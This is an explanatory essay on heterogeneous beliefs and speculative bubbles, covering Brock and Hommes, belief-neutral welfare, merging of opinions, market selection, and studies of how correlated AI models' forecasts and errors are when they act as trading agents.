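Unlike the traders described so far, those in *Heterogeneous beliefs and routes to chaos in a simple asset pricing model* (Brock and Hommes, 1998) choose between forecasting rules according to how much money each rule has recently made. In the simplest version, which Hommes describes, traders agree on the asset's fundamental value but disagree about where its price will go next. Fundamentalists expect the price to return to that value, while trend followers expect any gap between the two to grow. Only the fundamentalists have to pay for research.

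The share of traders who use rule h is

n_h = e^(βU_h) / (e^(βU_1) + e^(βU_2))

U_h is the profit, after costs, that rule h (1 or 2) made in the last period. The intensity of choice, β, measures how strongly traders respond to a difference in profits between the two rules. If β is 0, traders ignore profits and half of them use each rule. If β is very large, almost all of them use whichever rule made more profit in the last period.

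In Hommes's example, the interest rate is 10%, research costs 1 per period, and trend followers expect the next gap to be 1.2 times the last one they saw. The price then follows a simple rule:

1.1 × today's gap = share of trend followers × 1.2 × yesterday's gap

When the price is almost equal to the fundamental value, both rules make almost the same forecast and earn almost the same trading profit. They differ mainly in the cost of research, so most traders follow the trend. How many do so depends on β.

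| Intensity of choice (β) | Trend followers when the gap is tiny | Each gap as a multiple of the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.96 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.04 |

A small gap between the price and fundamental value closes in the first three rows but grows in the last. Gaps start to grow when trend followers reach eleven-twelfths of the market, at a β of about 2.4.

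In this example, a growing gap eventually stops growing. The overpriced asset doesn't rise fast enough to cover the interest, so trend followers lose money to the fundamentalists who bet against them. At first the loss is smaller than the cost of research, and most traders keep following the trend. As the gap widens, the loss grows, and more of them pay for research and become fundamentalists. For β between about 2.4 and 3.3, the two groups balance each other and the price stays too high or too low indefinitely. Above 3.3, so many traders become fundamentalists that the gap nearly closes, research is no longer worth its cost, and they switch back. The price then rises and falls in cycles. At still higher values of β, it becomes chaotic: its movements never repeat, and tiny differences at the start lead to quite different prices later.

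Prices can cycle even when research is free. Hommes also describes a version with free information and three kinds of trader: fundamentalists, permanent optimists and permanent pessimists. Its price starts to cycle once β is high enough, although it never becomes chaotic.

Traders who respond more to evidence about what works make the market less stable because that evidence, last period's profits, depends partly on what other traders were doing. It is a poor guide once everyone reacts to it. The price here is unstable when nearly all the traders have adopted the same rule, whereas in Geanakoplos's example prices fall because the asset passes from people with one belief to people with another. More disagreement would make the price here steadier. AI agents whose owners tell them to use whatever strategy made the most money last week could behave in this way even if they ran on different models.

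### Is the trading wasteful?

Speculation looks good by the traders' own expectations, since both sides of every trade expect to gain. In Christensen and Qin's (2012) model of investors with different priors, the public information system that is best by the investors' own beliefs is the one that produces the most abnormal trading, because it gives them the most chances to act on their disagreements.

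The traders' expectations can't all be right. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, a 2014 paper by Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong, proposes a different test that doesn't require anyone to know the true odds. An outside judge works out what everybody can expect using a single set of probabilities, which can be any trader's beliefs or any weighted average of the traders' beliefs. An outcome is inefficient by this "belief-neutral" standard if, whichever set the judge picks, some other outcome would have been better for everyone.

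In Ana and Ben's original bet on the drug trial, the asset pays 100 if the drug passes. Ana puts the chance at 60% and Ben at 50%, and he sells to her at 55. Suppose each also pays a broker 2, which covers the broker's costs. Each expects to gain 5 before the fee and 3 after it, so both still want to trade. The table shows how much judges with different beliefs would expect them to gain or lose.

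| Judge's probability that the drug passes | Ana | Ben | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (Ana's belief) | +3 | −7 | −4 |
| 55% (the average) | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| 50% (Ben's belief) | −7 | +3 | −4 |

Every judge finds that the pair lose 4 and can suggest something better for both of them. At 60%, Ben could give Ana 5 and skip the bet, which would leave her with 5 instead of 3 and cost him 5 instead of 7. At 50%, Ana could give Ben 5. The judges disagree about who should pay whom, but all agree that the bet is a waste. The same would be true without fees if Ana and Ben disliked risk, because the bet makes both their futures less certain and adds nothing to their combined wealth.

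The test doesn't rule out every trade between people who disagree. A farmer who sells wheat in advance may gain enough safety to outweigh the cost of the trade under any reasonable belief. In other cases the test is inconclusive. Suppose Ana and Ben are deciding whether to spend 55 on a factory that will be worth 100 if the drug passes and nothing if it fails. A judge with Ana's beliefs would build it, and a judge with Ben's would not.

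Ana might object that the test gives her own judgment no weight. She has thought about the drug, she is paying her own fees, and she doesn't care what she and Ben can expect as a pair. If the chance really is 60%, stopping the bet would make her lose an expected gain of 3 to protect Ben from a mistake he chose to make. The fact that one of them must be wrong gives her no reason to think that it is her. Her objection has some force against a ban on such bets, but less against the claim that they waste resources, since she could accept that claim and still want to trade. The objection is also weaker when an AI agent places the bet, because the 60% may come from the model's weights, and the owner who pays the fees may never have considered the drug.

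## Do different priors last, or do learning and losses remove them?

If Ana and Ben keep betting against each other, they will see more evidence about who is right, and the one who is wrong will tend to lose money. The disagreement could end because the evidence changes their minds, or because losses leave one of them with too little money to affect prices.

### When shared evidence brings people together

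In 1962, Blackwell and Dubins proved a theorem about people who have different priors but see the same data, whereas Aumann's theorem is about people with the same prior and different information. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains the main condition of the 1962 theorem, that neither person may rule out anything the other thinks possible. If Ana and Ben both meet it, each can be certain that their forecasts will eventually agree about every future event, not just the next observation.

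In a QuantEcon example, two people watch a coin being flipped. One first puts the chance of heads at 11% and the other at 89%, but neither is sure. After n flips with k heads, their estimates are (k + 1)/(n + 9) and (k + 8)/(n + 9). After 600 simulated flips of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, the estimates are about 63.5% and 64.7%. They still disagree more about the distant future. For example, their probabilities that the long-run share of heads will exceed about 64% differ by 23 percentage points.

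If one person is certain that a coin has a 30% chance of landing heads and another is certain that the chance is 75%, they will never agree, because each will attribute any surprising run of flips to luck. Harrison and Kreps's investors are just as certain of their different beliefs, so their bubble never fades.

The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement takes. QuantEcon simulated 80 coins whose chances of heads came from the first person's prior. After 2,000 flips, about a third of the pairs still differed by 30 percentage points or more on the probability of some event. Agreement was slowest for coins that almost never landed heads, because the second person had thought such coins extremely unlikely.

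### When people disagree about what the evidence means

Ana and Ben may agree about how many future laboratory reports will be favourable but still disagree about whether the drug works. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that a tiny doubt about how the reports relate to the drug's effectiveness can make the disagreement about the drug last forever.

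Suppose Ana starts out thinking there is a two-thirds chance that the drug works, and Ben thinks there is a one-third chance. Ana expects about 70% of reports to be favourable if it works and 30% if it doesn't. Ben expects 72% and 28%. Each is 99% sure that the true share of favourable reports will be within half a percentage point of what they expect, but allows a 1% chance that it could be anything. They then read an unlimited number of reports.

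| Share of reports that are favourable | Ana's final probability that the drug works | Ben's final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | over 99.9% | 33% |
| 72% | 67% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 67% | 33% |

If the share is 70%, Ana sees what she expected from a drug that works. Ben expected 72% or 28%, so he concludes that the reports are uninformative about the drug and returns to his prior. Their final probabilities differ by at least a third whatever the share is. Before reading any reports, each is almost certain that he or she will learn the truth and that the other won't.

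People sensibly start to doubt evidence that doesn't fit, as Ben does when he gives up on the reports over only two percentage points. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be damning, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest faulty instruments.

In the main example that Acemoglu and colleagues analyse, small doubts can cause lasting disagreement if the probability people assign to a surprise falls slowly with its size, but not if it falls as fast as in a normal distribution (the bell curve). People may also nearly agree for a long time before their beliefs diverge. So lasting disagreement isn't inevitable, but economists can't assume that long shared experience will give people a common prior.

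### A bubble among people who are still learning

Two investors can create a bubble even when they are certain to agree eventually. *Speculative Investor Behavior and Learning* (Morris, 1996) shows this with a version of Harrison and Kreps's model in which the investors learn. Each period, an asset pays either 1 or 0, with a fixed probability that nobody knows.

Suppose Ana starts by treating every possible chance of a payment as equally likely. After s payments in t periods, she puts the chance of a payment in the next period at (s + 1)/(t + 2). Ben uses the statistician Harold Jeffreys's prior, another standard choice for people who know nothing, and puts it at (s + ½)/(t + 1).

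| Payments so far | Ana's estimate | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None, before the first period | 50% | 50% |
| 3 in 4 periods | 67% | 70% |
| 1 in 4 periods | 33% | 30% |
| 30 in 40 periods | 73.8% | 74.4% |

At an interest rate of 5%, both value the asset at 10 before the first period. But Ben reacts more strongly to the payments, so he will value the asset more than Ana does after a good run and less after a bad one. Whoever owns the asset can therefore hope to resell it. Morris calculated that this raises the price by 8%, to 10.8. The premium shrinks towards zero as they learn but never reaches it.

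The size of the initial disagreement does not reliably predict whether there will be a bubble. The two people with the coin start 78 points apart, but trading an asset that paid 1 for each head would not create a bubble, because the second person would always be the more optimistic one.

Morris thought this could explain why newly listed companies often disappoint investors. He cites Jay Ritter's finding that their shares did 17% worse than the market on average in their first three years. The shortfall was 34% for companies less than a year old when they listed, and 4% for those over twenty years old. That fits the theory, since investors have less evidence about a young company and so can disagree more. But Ritter's figures don't show what the investors believed, and they might have overpaid for young companies for other reasons.

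### Do people with wrong beliefs lose their money?

*Two Views of Speculation in Financial Markets* (Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research, 2010) recounts Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that speculators who destabilize prices must, on average, buy high and sell low. They would therefore lose money, and Friedman expected them to eventually stop mattering.

A simple betting game shows how this could happen. Ana and Ben bet repeatedly on a fair coin, and the winning bets share the whole pool. Ben correctly puts the chance of heads at 50%, while Ana puts it at 60% and never changes her mind. Both have logarithmic utility, which means they value every doubling of their wealth equally. Given their beliefs, each does best by betting everything each round, split between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they believe.

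| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth before the flip | 100 | 100 |
| Bet on heads | 60 | 50 |
| Bet on tails | 40 | 50 |
| Wealth after heads | 109 | 91 |
| Wealth after tails | 89 | 111 |

Each head multiplies the ratio of Ana's wealth to Ben's by 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.8. One of each multiplies it by 0.96. The average change per round in the logarithm of the ratio is

½ ln 1.2 + ½ ln 0.8 ≈ −0.020

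At this rate, the ratio shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) in about 49 rounds. As Ana's wealth shrinks, the price of a claim that pays 1 on heads moves from 0.55 towards the correct 0.50.

Ana could still be richer than Ben through luck, but the chance of this falls from 28% after 49 rounds to about 1% after 500. Traders with small errors also last much longer than those with large ones. If Ana put the chance of heads at 51%, her relative wealth would take about 5,000 rounds to shrink by the same factor.

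In the game, Ana and Ben reinvest everything. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save and proved that those who predict badly still lose out if everyone is equally patient. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to a wide class of economies with complete markets, meaning that people can bet on anything that might happen. Who survives there depends on people's beliefs and patience, and not on their attitudes to risk.

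*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) explains why traders with wrong priors can lose all their wealth. Suppose Ana is certain that the share of heads in a long series of coin flips will settle at 60%. She will trade away all her wealth in futures where it settles anywhere else, in return for more in the futures she expects. Ben makes the opposite trade. If the share settles at 50%, Ben ends up with everything. A trader who starts out unsure but gives the truth some probability can learn, and will outlast Ana. Among such traders, those with fewer unknowns to learn about have an advantage.

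Patience matters because people who spend more have less left to bet. If Ben spends 3% of his wealth every round and Ana spends nothing, her wealth relative to his grows by about 2% over one head and one tail, so even though she is wrong, she will eventually own almost everything.

Losses can also only move wealth between beliefs that traders already hold. Suppose one bettor thinks a fair coin has a 40% chance of landing heads and another thinks 61%. With equal wealth, their errors almost cancel out and the price of a bet on heads is 0.505. But the first bettor is slightly closer to the truth and will eventually own nearly everything, so the price will move to 0.40. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that when wealth moves to the most accurate trader, the market loses the benefit of opposite errors cancelling out.

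### When losses don't remove the error

Blume and Easley's result can fail when markets are incomplete. If optimists push up the price of an asset and accurate traders can't easily bet against them, the accurate traders may sensibly decide that saving isn't worthwhile and spend more now, which shrinks their share of the wealth. The theorem also doesn't cover Harrison and Kreps's market, because a ban on short sales stops pessimists from making some of the bets they want.

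People may also keep affecting prices after they have lost most of their money. Kogan, Ross and colleagues argue in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (2006) that survival and influence on prices are separate questions. In a 2004 draft, Kogan and colleagues give the example of a stock that will pay between 0 and 1. In a market of people with logarithmic utility, it costs half as much as a bond certain to pay 1. Then a trader with almost no wealth enters and buys most of the income available in the worst cases, where the stock pays almost nothing. The trader can afford this because there is so little income to buy. But everyone else would then be nearly destitute in those cases, so they value safety much more, and the stock falls to about a quarter of the bond's price.

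In their main model, a permanent pessimist bets on disasters in a similar way. In one case, the pessimist starts with half of all wealth and has only 1% halfway through the model's timespan, but still distorts the prices of claims that pay out only in extremely bad times. Moderate optimists can outlast accurate traders if people are more cautious than Ana and Ben. Accurate traders then invest too safely for their wealth to grow as fast as possible, and a little optimism makes up for the caution.

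Kogan, Ross and colleagues later narrowed their own conclusion in *Market Selection* (2009), where they let people spend money along the way and used a stricter test of influence on prices. They found that people who forecast badly lose both their wealth and their influence if there is an upper limit on either the economy's total income or people's aversion to risking a given share of their wealth. Under either condition, a nearly bankrupt pessimist can distort prices for a long time but not forever.

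### What would remove disagreement between AI traders?

The experiments on Bayes' rule described earlier are some evidence that AI agents can learn from what they read, even though their weights usually stay fixed. They do not directly show that two trading agents would come to agree if both kept a record of the same payments, because they tested how models revise probabilities, not whether different models converge over months of trading.

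Whether different priors last would also depend on how much an agent remembers. If the two people with the coin remembered only the last 100 flips, their estimates would stay 6.4 points apart, because each new flip would replace an old one and the priors would keep the same influence. An agent that starts each session with an empty memory goes back to its prior each time.

Disagreements about what evidence means could last especially long because the models' weights are fixed. If two models read a company's price cut in opposite ways, as Ana and Ben did, more announcements won't change their weights. An agent could keep notes on how often its interpretation proved right and correct for its errors, but only if its instructions or its own reasoning led it to do so. This too is inferred from how the agents work rather than from experiments.

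The betting game applies most directly to an agent with its own account, like those on Robinhood. The agent's influence shrinks as it loses money, unless its owner adds more. But an owner would probably replace a losing AI model long before the account was empty, much as traders in Brock and Hommes's model switch to whichever rule made more money last time. Replacing models could remove bad beliefs faster than losses alone, but could also remove good ones. An owner who ran Ana and Ben as two agents and kept the richer one after 49 rounds would keep the wrong one 28% of the time. These predictions come from simple models, and owners may behave differently.

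New model releases may interrupt both learning and losses. Galanis observed that new AI models come out almost every quarter. Suppose an agent makes one bet a day and estimates a 50% chance as 55%. Over the roughly 63 trading days in a quarter, it would typically lose about 27% of its wealth relative to an accurate rival, a substantial loss but far from ruin. Trading faster wouldn't necessarily speed this up, because a hundred trades on one earnings report still test the agent's beliefs only once.

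When a developer replaces a model, every agent that moves to the new version gets new weights at about the same time. The agents may keep their notes but interpret them differently. If they also interpret news differently from agents on other models, a premium like the one in Morris's model could return with each release, even for a company with a long record. This is conjecture, since none of these theories includes traders whose priors change together on a release date. A release could also reduce disagreement if it moved many agents onto one model or onto models that interpret news in the same way.

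## How much do AI models differ in their beliefs when they share training data?

Developers train their language models on much of the same public text, so two different models may start from nearly the same prior. Researchers who compare models get results ranging from almost identical to only loosely related, in large part because they measure different kinds of similarity.

Suppose Ana and Ben are AI agents running on different models, and both value the asset in the drug trial at 50 because their models learned in training that half of all such drugs pass. If half do pass, this shared knowledge makes the price more accurate. If only 35% pass, and both models learned too high a figure because newspapers report successes more often than failures, this shared error puts the price above the true expected value. The price is still no higher than what Ana or Ben thinks the asset is worth, so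 this is a bubble in the ordinary economic sense but not in Werner's.

Suppose a laboratory report then arrives. If both agents raise their valuations by the same amount, they interpret the new information the same way, and the price moves without any trade. If they react differently, they may trade, and a resale bubble becomes possible. Shared knowledge makes models look alike in any test that counts correct answers, but it has no bearing on bubbles.

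### Do models make the same mistakes?

Looking only at mistakes is one way to exclude agreement that comes from shared knowledge. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and counted how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
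|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

More accurate models make more similar errors. On Helm, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average give the same wrong answer about 14 percentage points more often than two average models do. Sharing a developer adds only 2 points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

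These figures may overstate how much the models have in common, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong answers attracts 70% of those who err and the others attract 15% each, two unrelated test-takers who both err will choose the same wrong answer about 54% of the time, compared with 33% if all three were equally tempting. The questions that accurate models still miss may also be those with an especially tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. Accurate models could therefore make the same mistakes on a test without having similar beliefs about anything else.

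*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity between models that corrects for accuracy. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. A pair that matches on 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%, so it scores 0.5. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts different wrong answers as disagreement. Similarity on this measure also rises as models become more capable, though the measure doesn't correct for questions with an especially plausible wrong answer either.

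### Do they make the same forecasts?

Forecasting real events is closer to what a trader does. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events from the forecasting website Metaculus. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.78 when Spiro excluded questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concluded that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise".

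The trouble with this measure is that both errors contain the same outcome. Two models that always answered 50% would both be off by −0.5 when the event happened and by +0.5 when it didn't, so their errors would correlate perfectly. Even models with nothing in common get a high score. Suppose two models choose every probability at random between 0 and 100%, and half of the events happen. Their forecasts are unrelated, but the correlation between their errors is

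(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

Here 1/4 is the variance of the outcome, which both errors share, and 1/12 is the variance of each model's random forecasts. Together they give a correlation of 0.75. Spiro's 0.77 is barely higher, so it isn't enough to show that the models have similar beliefs. Spiro contrasts it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that comparison is fair only if the shared outcome contributes as much to the human correlations.

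The difference between two models' errors on the same question equals the difference between their forecasts, because the outcome cancels out. Spiro's figures for accuracy, bias and correlation imply a root-mean-square gap of about 25 percentage points between GPT-4o and Claude, and about 29 between Gemini and either of the others. This kind of average gives large gaps extra weight. Both figures are well above the 10 points that separated Ana and Ben at the start.

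Spiro's better evidence of shared error is that all three models overestimated the probability of events, by 7 to 14 points on average. People seem to have made similar errors first. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters on Metaculus overestimated most in roughly the same subjects as the models, and both were about 25 points too high on technology questions. If the models learned these errors from human writing, human traders may struggle to correct them. But Spiro compared only five subjects, and only 16 of the questions from that period were about technology, so the resemblance could be partly luck.

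Other studies compare models' forecasts directly, without using the outcomes. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup before they were played. The average correlation between two models' probabilities was 0.943. Much of this agreement probably comes from shared knowledge, since any competent forecaster knows which teams are strong. When the models could search the web, they also often cited betting odds, which would make any group's forecasts more similar.

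Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, give an identity that measures the disagreement that remains. For squared errors,

error of the average forecast = average error − average squared distance from the average forecast

Averaging forecasts reduces their squared error more when the forecasts differ more. Suppose Ana says 60%, Ben says 50%, and the drug passes. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.25, an average of 0.205, while their average forecast of 55% has a squared error of 0.2025. The improvement of 0.0025 is the square of the 5 points between each forecast and the average, and it would be the same if the drug had failed. Averaging the seven World Cup models' forecasts improved their score by only 0.0047 across the three possible results of a match, so a typical probability was about 4 points from the group's average.

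Aitchison and colleagues found that models' forecasts varied more on 113 Metaculus questions, such as whether the chat company Discord would announce plans to go public. Every model received the same retrieved evidence. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made similar forecasts, but Grok 4's differed more, as did those of a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b with extra training in forecasting. How much models agree therefore depends on the question.

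Models may share less error with markets than with each other. *TimeSeek* (2026) found correlations between 0.19 and 0.41 when comparing the size of models' errors with the size of errors in prediction-market prices. Ignoring the direction of the errors removes most of the problem with Spiro's measure.

### How many independent forecasters is a group worth?

Averaging cancels independent errors but not shared ones. If N forecasters have errors with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average error is

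σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

The average of N independent forecasters would have variance σ²/N. The group is therefore worth as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent forecasters, which is its effective number of forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to Kish's work on survey sampling in 1965. The table shows how quickly correlation limits the value of a crowd.

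| Forecasters | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

However large the group, it can never be worth more than 1/r.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured r, the correlation between models' errors, for small language models. Each model had to pick the true statement from a pair, and its error was whether it picked wrongly, so two models guessing at random would have a correlation of zero. The correlation was 0.70 between copies of one model and 0.40 between models from different families. Ten copies therefore count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.7), or about 1.4, independent forecasters.

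When Begin and colleagues had copies of Llama 3.1 8B trade with one another, adding copies didn't make the market more accurate. With between 5 and 40 copies, the market's answer was right 66% to 70% of the time, while a single copy was right 70% of the time. The effective number of independent traders stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 throughout.

A different task gave almost the same correlation between models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labeled 1,000 items, and their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

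Begin and colleagues also found that preference training is one cause of the similarity between copies. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually use this training to make it produce the answers that people or other models prefer. In one model family, preference training raised the error correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 for a model with 8 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), and from 0.47 to 0.75 for one with 70 billion. The rise was even larger in a second family, but its starting model was barely better than guessing.

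This experiment compared copies of one model, so it shows that preference training makes a model more likely to repeat its own mistakes, but not that it makes different models more alike. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where models trained on human writing may share unusually many errors. Begin and colleagues tested no model above 70 billion parameters and no question with more than two answers. The formula gives every forecaster equal weight, while a market gives more weight to traders with more money or confidence.

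### Do they read the same news alike?

Models with the same information can still react differently to a company's announcement. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, gave models from seven developers the question-and-answer sessions from 1,946 earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with analysts. The models scored each session on 13 measures, such as the managers' tone, clarity and exposure to political risk. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.52, but it was 0.85 for tone and only 0.32 for integrity.

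The retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs in one call. OpenAI's model scored the company's political risk at 0.75, and Qwen's scored it at 0. Both models cited the tariffs but differed on whether tariffs count as political risk, and sharing the transcript wouldn't resolve that difference.

Boustanifar and Mansouri also split the variation in scores into parts, which correspond roughly to different effects in a market:

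| Source of variation | Average share | Likely effect if the scores were valuations |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between calls that all the models see | 34% | The price moves |
| Some models always score higher than others | 33% | Some traders are permanent optimists |
| A model reacts differently to a particular call | 32% | Traders change places and trade |

Only the last part resembles the disagreement in Harrison and Kreps's model, where the two groups alternate as the more optimistic one. That part may be smaller for the judgments that matter most to traders. For tone, differences that all the models detect account for 74% of the variation, which leaves 26% for the other two parts together. Newer and stronger models also disagreed less, though a substantial gap remained.

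Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, showed six AI services 133,867 headlines about American companies from 2023 and 2024 and asked how each headline would affect the company's share price over the next day, week and month. The services answered on a scale from 0 to 100, and their scores had an average standard deviation of 8 points for the next day and 15 for the next week.

One headline reported that the cinema chain AMC was selling its stake in a Saudi joint venture. Four AI services rated the news good for the shares over the next day, while OpenAI's and Google's rated it bad. For the next month, OpenAI's and Google's rated it good, and Mistral's, which had rated it good for the next day, rated it bad. An agent that followed Mistral's ratings would have bought the shares intending to sell them within weeks, and agents that followed OpenAI's might have bought them from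 it. OpenAI's and Microsoft's services disagreed about the next day even though both ran on OpenAI models, so having different developers can't explain all of the disagreement. Some of it may come from small differences in version or setup.

Disagreement among the models seems to matter in real markets. When it was one standard deviation higher, abnormal trading volume was 4.64% higher the next day, and returns over the rest of the week were 0.12% lower. The lower returns fit Miller's argument that disagreement makes shares too expensive when short selling is difficult. That link weakened by 67% during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that people using these tools helped to cause it. But Boustanifar and Mansouri found no relation between the models' disagreement and trading volume. They studied only large companies, and most of their measures aren't about prices. Neither study observed AI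 agents placing orders.

Two studies of other financial forecasts found partial agreement. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) asked models to forecast earnings from company filings. On average, each model's forecasts were slightly below the middle of professional analysts' forecasts, but only 41% of individual forecasts fell within the analysts' range. In *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025), three models simulated traders reacting to European Central Bank press conferences. The models agreed only moderately about how much the traders would disagree, with scores of 0.41 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement.

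Models look more alike when they respond to a few numbers instead of a long text. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the asset's fair value, recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and fair value, then correlated what was left, so the correlation excludes both the outcome and the models' shared tendency to buy underpriced assets. Averaging any number of models could reduce the variance of the remaining reactions only from 0.021 to 0.010, about the same reduction as averaging two independent traders.

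More capable models reacted more alike, and having the same developer made no detectable difference. The seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the result is less certain than it would be with 21 independent pairs. Ross and colleagues note that similar reactions can help a market when the models' shared interpretation is right and harm it when it is wrong.

### What could make AI traders differ?

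Researchers have tested five ways to make a group of models more varied. Begin and colleagues tested roles, temperature (a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words) and model families. Aitchison and colleagues tested the other two.

| Change | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Give ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert | Error correlation falls from 0.60 to 0.44 |
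| Give ten copies different temperatures | Error correlation falls from 0.60 to 0.45, and accuracy from 70% to 66% |
| Compare models from different families instead of copies | Error correlation is 0.40 instead of 0.68 |
| Remove Grok 4 from the best team of forecasters | Score falls by 1.7 points |
| Remove the model with extra training in forecasting | Score falls by 0.6 points |

The last two rows use a scale on which always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Aitchison and colleagues tried all 101 permitted ways of drawing five forecasts from their five models. The best team used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because the other could take its place. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model but the hardest to replace. The results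 cover 113 questions and come without margins of error, so the order of these effects is more reliable than their size.

Raising the temperature of every copy from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the error correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped from 71% to 62%. Averaging several runs would remove most of the variety that temperature adds, but not the effect of a role or of different weights. Roles are easy to assign and didn't reduce accuracy, but they add variety to a market only if owners choose different ones, and thousands of customers who copy the same popular instructions would get the same role.

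Private data can also make agents differ. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that agents with different pieces of evidence avoid herding and revise their forecasts more substantively than agents with identical evidence. It doesn't give the size of the effect. By itself, private data changes what information an agent has but doesn't change its prior. If a firm fine-tunes a model on its own trading records, meaning it trains the existing model further on them, that data becomes part of its agent's prior.

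Using models from more developers helps up to a point. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 AI forecasters in 16 comparison groups, some of which overlapped. In 11 groups, at least one combined pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest forecaster. Each group had about 70 pairs, so a few may have won partly by luck. Adding more models didn't consistently improve the result, which is what we would expect if the later models mostly repeated the earlier ones' errors.

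A varied set of models may not produce varied orders, because agents can choose not to trade. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated a market with 15 agents, five each running small models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. When a company announced layoffs in plain factual terms, the Mistral agents traded at 14% of their opportunities and placed 17.5% of the orders. When the announcement included explanations, they traded at 75% of their opportunities and placed 57% of the orders, and the agents as a whole switched from net selling to net buying.

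That change altered several things about the text at once, including its length. In a second study, Li and Bandyopadhyay kept the facts of six new announcements the same and added one favourable and one unfavourable comment. This shifted about a fifth of the orders from some model families to others, and about a seventh when they repeated the test with different wording. Which families gained depended on the event and, in half of the events, also on the wording. The three groups of models were the same size every time, so a regulator who only counted the models in use would have missed these shifts.

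## Do bubbles form when AI models trade with one another in laboratory markets?

Some language models produce large bubbles when they trade with copies of themselves, while others keep the price almost exactly at fundamental value. Markets that mix different models are harder to predict. Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of experiment that economists had already run with people, so the results can be compared with those from human traders.

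### A market where everyone can work out the value

In 1988, Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams showed that people trading in a laboratory can produce bubbles and crashes even when they have perfect information about the asset. Henning, Ojha and colleagues adapted a later variant of this experiment for AI agents in *LLM Trading* (2025). Each trader starts with 4 shares and 100 in cash. In every round, a share pays 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. After 30 rounds, the experimenters buy back every share for 14.

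A share pays 0.7 per round on average, and 14 in cash earns the same amount in interest. A share is therefore worth 14 in every round to anyone who doesn't mind risk. Traders can't borrow or sell short.

When people trade in this market, the price typically rises to about three times the fundamental value and then crashes as the last round approaches, according to Henning and Camerer's *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science*. The rules make bubbles easy to sustain because they give traders plenty of cash. If nobody traded, each person's cash would grow from 100 to about 618 on average, while their shares would still be worth 56. Short selling is also banned, and Weitzel and colleagues saw the most overpricing under these two conditions.

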